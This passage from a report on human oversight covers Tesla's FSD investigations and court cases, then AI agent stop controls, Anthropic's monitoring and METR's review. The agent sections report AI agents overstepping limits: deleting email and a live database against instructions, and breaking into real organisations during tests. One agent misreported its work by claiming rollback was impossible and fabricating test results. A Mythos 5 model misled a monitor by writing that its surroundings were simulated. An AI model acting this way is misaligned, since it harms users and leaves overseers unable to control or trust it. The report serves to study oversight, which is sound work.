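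NHTSA is investigating whether FSD warns drivers soon enough when sun glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the problem, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact.

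This failure can occur even when the driver is watching the road rather than a phone. In glare, a driver may assume that the car still detects the vehicle ahead, and unless the car warns them, they have no obvious way of learning that it has lost track of that vehicle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they were responsible for intervening to avoid the hazard.

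Tesla started developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The investigation reached the engineering analysis stage in March 2026 and covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that this stage typically comes before a recall. NHTSA has not yet ordered one.

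NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a second federal investigation in October 2025 into cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency had just over 50 reports at the start and about 80 by that December, 62 of them from Tesla drivers. Those drivers noticed the mistakes, at least afterwards, but may not have noticed in time to prevent them.

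Outsiders have trouble following the individual cases. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three further deaths in federal filings in November and noted that the public cannot read much of the records. In these filings, "engaged" means that the system was reported to be on. It does not establish that the system caused the crash or what the driver was doing.

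### An override at full speed

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Marta Avila, who was 76. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, released preliminary findings a month later. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had switched on FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

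The car was travelling at over 70 miles an hour on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI work at Tesla, had already given a similar account on social media. He added that the pedal was still down after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The pedal data make it much less likely that FSD failed, but they do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches about FSD not being aggressive enough. He might have accelerated deliberately, mistaken one pedal for the other or lost consciousness with his foot down. Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July (ABC News' *Driver in deadly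 Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026)). The NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

Whatever the reason, the crash shows that a person's power to intervene can add danger as well as remove it. The earlier formula for harm leaves this out because it counts only the software's mistakes. A fuller version adds the harm that people cause by interfering with actions that were safe:

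harm = N × p × (1 − c × d) + N × (1 − p) × f

Here f is the share of safe actions that the person turns into harmful ones. Suppose a car makes 10,000 manoeuvres, of which 10 are dangerous, and the driver sees all 10 and corrects 9. If f is one in 5,000, the driver also makes about two safe manoeuvres dangerous. The driver would then cause more dangerous manoeuvres than they failed to prevent, but the total of about three would still be lower than the ten without them.

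Software could block full acceleration towards a house. But drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to escape danger, and a car that ignores the pedal because it has misread the road could also kill someone. A limit that applied only at low speeds, with an obstacle straight ahead, would be easier to justify than a general power to override the driver.

### Five seconds or thirty

The Texas driver overrode FSD before the impact, so whether the crash counts as an FSD crash depends on how recently the system had been on. Tesla counts a crash in its safety statistics if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes, uses a 30-second window. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated the difference, according to Senator Markey's office (2026).

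Suppose FSD stops a car on a railway crossing. The driver takes over and tries to reverse, but a train hits the car 12 seconds later. If a crash is attributed to FSD only when the software was active within five seconds of impact, this one counts as a crash in ordinary driving, even though FSD stopped the car on the tracks.

A longer window can include crashes that have nothing to do with the software. A driver might switch FSD off at the entrance to a car park and scrape a pillar 25 seconds later. Tesla has described its five-second rule as conservative, because it includes some crashes that happened after the driver took over. For its investigation of poor visibility, NHTSA asked for crashes within 15 seconds.

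The earlier data on accidental steering overrides give a rough idea of how many crashes a five-second window can miss. In 43 of those 55 crashes, the impact came within five seconds of the override, so up to 12, or about a fifth, could fall outside a window that started when the steering switched off. This is one unusual type of crash, however, and the share could be much smaller or larger for others.

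Tesla could largely settle this dispute by publishing the crash totals for windows of 5, 15 and 30 seconds. If the totals were nearly the same, the choice of window would not matter much. If they differed, investigators could check how many of the additional crashes began with a mistake by the software.

Tesla executives claimed that a car using FSD was "10x safer" or had 85 per cent fewer crashes. In response, senators accused Tesla of comparing unlike crashes, and of comparing its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet. Tesla receives data mainly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police set off an airbag. Counting only airbag crashes for one group of cars and all police-reported crashes for another would make the first group appear about five and a half times safer, even if both crashed equally often.

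Even a perfectly accurate crash rate for FSD would measure the software and the driver together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99 in 100, one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. That rate would not be evidence that the car can safely drive alone. The same rate could come from software that makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles and a driver who catches none.

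### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with the plaintiffs, but the claim against Tesla went to trial. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's share of the damages as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

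Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and he was not looking at the road. The defence looked strong because the manual forbade almost everything he was doing. But the jury also considered how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot, and decided that this had helped make him inattentive.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She ruled that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had argued that the verdict was contrary to Florida law and common sense, and that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026).

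The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, and its allies urged the court to throw out the verdict. They argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive.

A carmaker needs to know in advance what the law requires. But safeguards that are adequate for a simple system may be inadequate for one that does much more of the driving, which was NHTSA's complaint about Autopilot. The verdict does not make Tesla responsible for every distracted driver. Another jury could reach a different result if the driver had ignored ten alarms, or if the advertising had been clearer.

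### The safety driver in Tempe

An earlier case in Arizona ended with a criminal conviction for the person behind the wheel and no charge against Uber. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

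Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

The investigators concluded that the crash probably happened because Vasquez was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road. They also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its safety drivers. Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

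Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls people in this position "moral crumple zones." A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator can take the moral and legal blame when a system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. The operator's apparent responsibility protects the technology and the company behind it.

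The idea explains how letting a person stop the system at any time can be useful to a company even when it does not make anyone safer. If the driver can brake, the company can blame nearly any crash on the driver's failure to do so. Chiodo and colleagues gave a similar warning about scapegoats.

Tempe fits the description only in part. Vasquez was paid to watch the road and could have done so, and Uber's bad decisions do not remove her responsibility for her own. But Uber chose to have one person monitor a car that mostly drove itself for hours at a time, and to remove the automatic braking that might have compensated for a lapse. It had good reason, from vigilance research, to expect that some safety drivers would stop paying attention.

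Criminal law was poorly suited to dividing blame between the driver and the company. A prosecutor has to prove a case against each defendant separately, and it is often hard to prove that a company committed a crime. The jury in the Benavides civil case could instead assign each a percentage of the fault, so a driver can be mainly at fault and the company still has to pay for making the driver's mistake more likely.

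### California's case against the names

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against the manufacturer and dealer licences it had issued to Tesla, over marketing that had begun in May 2021. State law prohibits misleading advertising about what a car can do, so the department did not have to prove that the marketing had caused any particular crash.

Tesla then replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept the name "Autopilot". An administrative judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and, that November, proposed suspending each licence for 30 days, which would have interrupted manufacturing and sales in the state.

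On 16 December, the department accepted the finding that both terms were misleading but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

Tesla responded that no customer had complained about the name. This is weak evidence that nobody misunderstood it. A driver who believes the car needs less supervision than it does has no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and even then may not realise that the name contributed.

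Tesla complied anyway, and by 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It avoided both suspensions and lost no days of production or sales. The process took almost five years from the first advertisements.

The new wording should give buyers a more accurate idea of their role, but it does not by itself keep them attentive. Someone who knows they are supervising can still get bored after 40 minutes. People who bought their cars between 2021 and 2026 have also already seen the older advertising.

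### Marketing offences in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making some misleading marketing a crime. It allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act then creates two offences for businesses that market vehicles to the people who will use them:

- A business may not use certain restricted words or symbols to promote driving technology in a vehicle without that authorisation. Ministers specify the restricted terms in regulations.
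- A business may not market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely and legally without monitoring.

The first offence is simple to apply once the list of terms exists, because a prosecutor only has to check the advertisement against it. A company can avoid that offence by inventing a new term, so the second offence covers the overall impression an advertisement gives. A court might have to decide, for example, whether "Supervised" in brackets is enough to correct the impression that "Full Self-Driving" creates.

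The government consulted on restricted terms in 2025 and planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Neither offence would require proof that a driver had stopped paying attention or that a crash had happened, which makes them easier to enforce than a claim like the one in Benavides. But they regulate only how companies describe their systems, so a company could describe a Level 2 system accurately and still sell it with a poor attention check.

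The Act also generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives while it is driving itself, and makes the company that obtained the authorisation answerable to the regulator. A driver using a Level 2 system has no such immunity, even if misleading advertising persuaded them they could look away.

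## Stopping a personal AI agent while it works

A Tesla driver can switch off automated driving by pressing the brake. Personal AI agents, which work in a user's email, files and online accounts, often have no equally simple control. The user may have to type "stop" into a chat, and whether the agent stops depends on how the software handles that message.

The stated level of control for many of these agents is stop-at-any-time. For that to protect the user, four things have to happen:

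1. Notice: the user realises that the agent is doing something wrong.
2. Reach: the user gets to a working control, which may be on another device.
3. Obey: the software halts the agent and anything it has started in the background.
4. Undo: the user reverses what the agent did in the meantime.

### Typing "stop" and ending the process

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the conversation to the model, and the model's reply names an action, such as deleting an email. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

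If the program recognises a message as a stop command, it ends the loop regardless of what the model would have done. Otherwise, it adds the message to the conversation, and the model has to interpret it on its next call. The model will often comply, but it might take "stop" to refer only to the last email, or give the original task more weight. It also can't react while a long command is running.

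Ending the process shuts down the program. The model could still produce text ordering another deletion, though nothing would carry it out. But a script the agent started separately, or a job on another company's server, may keep running.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a messaging app. According to her posts, quoted by Willison (2026), she had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

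This had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. She said her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then started deleting email.

Yue's approval rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation. The agent already had the power to delete, so once that sentence was gone, nothing required it to wait for her approval. If Yue had given it read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

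SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, and the agent replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question reminded the agent of the rule and a language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of why it acted.

Yue noticed the problem quickly and already had her phone in her hand. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent there.

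Her messages probably failed because OpenClaw's code didn't recognize them as stop commands. Before a change recorded in *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, OpenClaw stopped a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Capitalization didn't matter, but any extra word prevented a match. "Stop" alone would have worked, as readers told Yue, according to Tom's Hardware. "STOP OPENCLAW" would have gone to the model as ordinary text. This explanation applies only if she was running a version from before the change.

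Within days, the developers added stop commands that match her messages almost word for word. The first version of the change still excluded "do not do that", but the OpenClaw (2026) release notes list it as a stop command, along with equivalents of "stop" in other languages.

OpenClaw still requires a stop command to exactly match a phrase on the list in its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. This prevents it from halting when someone asks it to "stop the newsletter from arriving", which is a task. But "stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list either, so by default that message reaches the model at the next break in its work. Users can choose a setting in which any new message aborts the current run, but then they also interrupt the agent whenever they add a detail.

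Even the right command can fail. Until a fix in June 2026, "/stop" did nothing while OpenClaw was compacting a conversation at a user's command, according to the Openclaw Newsletter (2026). OpenClaw also ignores "/stop" if the sender isn't on its list of permitted users (All Things How). According to OpenClaw's documentation, a user ends a background process by asking the agent to run a "kill" command, so the third step involves the model again.

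### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records that the agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes, and that it also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

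Yue tried to interrupt her agent while it was working, but Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterwards, when a stop command could no longer help. He needed the fourth step, and the agent misled him about it by saying that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring an earlier one was impossible. He later found that the rollback did work, according to his posts in LatestLY. A user who believed the agent's claim might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

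Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He announced several changes:

- Replit began automatically separating the database used for development from the live one, and promised to make code freezes hold (Tom's Hardware).
- It improved its rollback system and was developing a mode in which the agent only plans (The Weekly Swarm).
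- Masad also said that backups had existed and offered Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

Separating the databases is the most important of these, provided the agent cannot access the live one, because it works even if the model ignores every instruction. The code freeze and Yue's approval rule each failed because the user had stated a limit that the software did not enforce.

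In tests, agents fairly often do things their users have not authorised. SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which this happened in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate in everyday use could be very different, since it depends on which tasks people give their agents.

### Forty seconds

Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting one email a second. The user takes 25 seconds to notice and 10 to find the right control, and the stop command takes effect 5 seconds later. By then, the agent has deleted 40 emails.

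The designer can reduce the damage without making the user any faster. If the agent makes r deletions a second, the user takes t seconds to stop it, and each deletion becomes final only after a delay of d seconds, then:

permanent deletions = r × (t − d), or zero if d is at least as long as t

This assumes that stopping the agent also cancels the deletions that are still waiting. If it doesn't, the delay only postpones the loss.

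| Arrangement | Emails lost for good | Emails to restore |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion a second, final at once | 40 | 0 |
| One deletion every ten seconds, final at once | 4 | 0 |
| One a second, each final after 30 seconds | 10 | 0 |
| One a second, each final after 60 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| One a second, into a bin that keeps email for 30 days | 0 | 40 |

The speed limit is the most annoying of these for ordinary use. Deleting 3,000 unwanted emails would take 50 minutes at one a second but more than eight hours at one every ten seconds. A 60-second delay before each deletion would add only a minute in total, because the delays can run at the same time.

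A speed limit also has to apply to the number of emails affected rather than the number of commands. A limit of one command every ten seconds would have done little to slow Yue's agent, which issued a command to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

Real agents can be much faster than the one in the example. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor took nine seconds, so a user who needed 40 seconds to stop it would have saved nothing. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. If it worked at a steady pace, a user who stopped it after 40 seconds would have lost about 18,600 files and saved the rest.

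The delay needs to be longer than the time people take to notice, which can be far more than 25 seconds. Someone who leaves the agent running overnight might not check on it for eight hours. At one email a second, it would delete 28,800 emails in that time, and a 60-second delay would save only the last 60. A 30-day bin would save them all, but the user would also need a record of what the agent deleted, to avoid restoring thousands of emails they had deleted themselves.

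A personal AI agent must not be able to permanently erase the files it deletes. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who had asked it to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that he recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

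Some actions are harder to reverse than moving a file to the bin. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, but the user can't take the message back once the recipient has read it. Asking for approval beforehand makes more sense for these actions than for routine deletions, provided there are few enough requests for the user to read them.

### What the AI Agent Index found

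Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. OpenClaw was not among them. The researchers used public documents, product demonstrations and replies from developers, and recorded these features:

| Feature | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Runs autonomously, with no documented stop option | 4 |
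| Detailed record of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed record | 6 |
| "Watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| Command-line or developer tool that asks before sensitive operations | 3 |
| Browser agent that asks only before high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 |

The four products without a documented stop option were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Six products are in neither of the first two rows. Some may not need a separate stop control, since several chat assistants carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user.

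Some products may have a stop button that does not appear in the Index. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information about a feature and "None" when they confirmed that it is absent. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 per cent had responded in any way by publication, and only four made substantive comments.

A control that users can't find is about as useful as no control when they are watching an agent delete their files. The difference matters to a company choosing an agent, because the vendor can fix an undocumented control by writing a help page but has to change the product to add a missing one. For example, OpenClaw's old code accepted "wait" as a stop command, but the current help page doesn't list it. The command may still work, but a user could find out only by trying it or reading the code.

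A documented stop control may not work. Staufer and colleagues did not run experiments on the agents, so they did not confirm that the stop mechanisms documented for 20 products work. OpenClaw's "/stop" command would have counted as documented even while the compaction fault remained.

The Index also found large differences in how much users can intervene. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser and Browser Use's agent cannot easily redirect the agent between sending a request and getting the result. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents or withdraw the whole deployment, but not halt a single run. A manager might hesitate to use either control if one agent is sending bad emails while twenty others are doing useful work.

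### The right key and the person responsible

Coding agents have stop keys, but the keys don't always do what a worried user would expect. In GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent, Ctrl+C is the hard stop, while Esc is for gradual intervention. What Esc does depends on the moment:

- If Copilot is working and nothing is queued, the user must press Esc twice within half a second to cancel.
- If other requests are queued, the second press removes the latest one, and the current work continues.
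- If Copilot is asking for permission, one press refuses that request, and Copilot carries on without the refused tool.

This is convenient for users who know about it, but others may press Esc, see something disappear from the screen and assume that the agent has stopped.

Anthropic lists Ctrl+C as the way to cancel what Claude Code is generating. To stop its background subagents (helper agents that work separately), the user must press Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K twice within three seconds. The second press prevents accidental stops, but a user who knows only Ctrl+C could leave the subagents running.

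Vendors could test this step by asking ordinary users to stop an agent without looking up the command, then measuring the time until its last action. A product that passes with an expert at the keyboard might still fail with someone on a phone.

Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents often leave part of the safety work to their customers. HubSpot's customers, for example, decide whether an agent's actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, and customers can't inspect the underlying model, so after an accident each could reasonably blame the other.

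Masad accepted that Replit should have made the deletion impossible. Yue, however, called her own case a "rookie mistake", as SmarterArticles reports. She had given an agent the power to delete real email after testing it only on a small inbox, but she had also told it to wait for her approval, watched it work and ordered it to stop in plain English. OpenClaw's developers were responsible for the fault they fixed by adding her phrases to the list.

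## Reviewing AI agents after they have acted: Anthropic's internal monitoring

People can only use a stop button in time if they are watching, and nobody can watch every agent in a company that runs thousands of them. Such a company can use report-afterwards for much of the work. Software records what the agents do and flags anything suspicious, and people read some of what it flags. Anthropic partly relies on this approach to monitor the Claude agents its own staff use. In August 2026 it published a long argument that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked that argument against non-public material. Several security tests that went wrong the same year show how long a harmful act can go unnoticed.

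### What a later review can do

If an agent weakens a security setting and someone reads the record two days later, the reviewer can restore the setting and find out why the agent changed it and who gave the agent the power to do so. But if the agent sent the company's secrets to a stranger, the reviewer can't get them back.

A later review can still prevent harm that takes several steps. If a dangerous plan needs ten days and reviewers are never more than two days behind, they can stop it by catching an early step. Their chance of doing so depends on every stage of the review. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a month, of which 100 are harmful:

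- The company records 95 per cent of sessions, including 95 of the harmful ones.
- Software flags 80 per cent of those, or 76. It also flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless sessions, or about 4,750.
- Staff have time to read half of the flagged sessions, chosen at random. These include 38 harmful ones.
- Staff recognise 90 per cent of those, or 34.

Every stage works fairly well, yet the company finds only a third of the harmful sessions. Only about one in 60 files that its staff read is harmful, so the staff may stop reading closely.

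If the monitoring software has a one-in-three chance of catching each step, a plan spread over five sessions would escape notice about one time in eight. It would escape notice more often if the same feature of the plan misled the software every time.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to 15 July, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developers' intentions. The February rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

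Much of Anthropic's case concerns the models themselves. It argues that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also argues that safeguards would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave during internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the model had severe, hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour.

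Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. Its description of internal monitoring also distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after an agent has acted, from blocking measures, which include sandboxes, pull request reviews and software that stops an action before it takes effect. The stated level of control is therefore a mixture of the two, and control over irreversible acts has to come mainly from the blocking measures.

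The same document disclosed that safeguards had been missing in some places. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one case, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The Next Web reports another, in which filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

### METR's second opinion

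On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

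This endorsement is much weaker than it first appears. A company's agents may do little harm because monitors catch their harmful acts, or because the agents can't yet do anything catastrophic. Only the first explanation is evidence of human control, and the second will stop being reassuring as models improve.

METR had read the internal version of the *Risk Report*, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had some reason to expect this, since METR (2026) had already reported that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring software and found weaknesses.

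After Anthropic commented on the review before publication, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's report had included a section on the monitoring's "important limitations", so the company had not presented the monitoring as complete. The two organisations agreed on the rating but disagreed about how much evidence supported it.

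### Tests that reached real organisations

In a common cybersecurity test, an AI model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models taking such tests had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

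The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Both companies believed the machines were cut off, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a different mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff deliberately left internet access open so agents could download tools, but didn't expect the agents to target real people. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

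| | Anthropic's first three disclosures | Anthropic's fourth disclosure | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the acts happened | From April 2026 | January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| When the operator learned of them | 24 July | August | 28 July |
| Who found them, and how | Anthropic, by searching 141,006 old test runs | Anthropic, after finding runs that its July search had missed | AISI's security team, after an alert about data leaving its systems |
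| What the operator believed | No internet access | No internet access | Internet access was on, for downloading tools |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. That day, Anthropic found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified the three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

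The records were therefore good enough to reveal the incidents within about a day, but for roughly three months nobody had examined them closely enough. The oversight was nominally report-afterwards, but in practice it was closer to level 8 of the ten-level scale, where the computer informs people only if they ask.

Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, its Mythos 5 model published harmful software in a public software library. The library's security system removed the software after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic's review in July allowed the company to warn the affected organisations, but it came long after the damage could have been prevented.

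### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic's July search missed some of the test runs with internet access. The company noticed this in August while gathering records to share with METR, and one of the missing runs contained the January incident. METR's involvement helped uncover the incident before METR had investigated anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged record would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. At that scale, software has to do nearly all the reading, and people depend on it to select what they see.

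The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI had run its test 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

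On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged an unusual transfer of data. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. By then, the agents had been acting for up to three days. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and an agent that caused no unusual data transfers could have continued for longer.

In the most serious attempt, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, stopped the attempt by refusing.

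Like the testers who approved most of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, the maintainer had to approve or refuse an action before it took effect, but was in a better position to refuse. The maintainer had authority over the project and a specific proposal to examine, and no agent's work was on hold awaiting approval. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch such attempts, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

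AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the actions in nine Mythos 5 runs as affecting real people and organisations. Both can be accurate, since the maintainer had to deal with the agent even though its attempt failed.

### When the record misleads the reviewer

Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the first three incidents it disclosed:

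- New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.
- The cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three.
- The check used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.
- New monitors that review records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The after-the-fact monitor read this and concluded that no real harm was occurring.

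Anthropic's investigators had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because Claude had treated the targets as part of the exercise in its written reasoning. In a later experiment, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier history, and these copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. In another, they edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

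By September Anthropic had changed its explanation. It concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. It also concluded that its own earlier claims about the model's beliefs were too strong to base only on what the model had written. This correction took weeks of experiments that nobody could have done while an agent was running, so it had to come from a later review.

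An agent's reasoning can also reveal a harmful plan when its actions look innocent, so hiding the reasoning from every monitor would make such plans harder to catch. A company could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another, like the check in Claude Code, that doesn't.

The results for the new monitors need some caution because Anthropic tested the monitors on incidents it already understood, and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour are harder to catch. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had also announced wider changes, including more thorough monitoring and stricter requirements for outside companies that test its models without the usual safeguards. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

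### What outside reviewers could see

The public could learn that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked only because METR had read unpublished material. How much METR sees has varied considerably from one piece of work to another:

- For a review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.
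- In February and March, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a trial assessment of their internal agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the results, and METR had more access and editorial independence than in its previous reviews.
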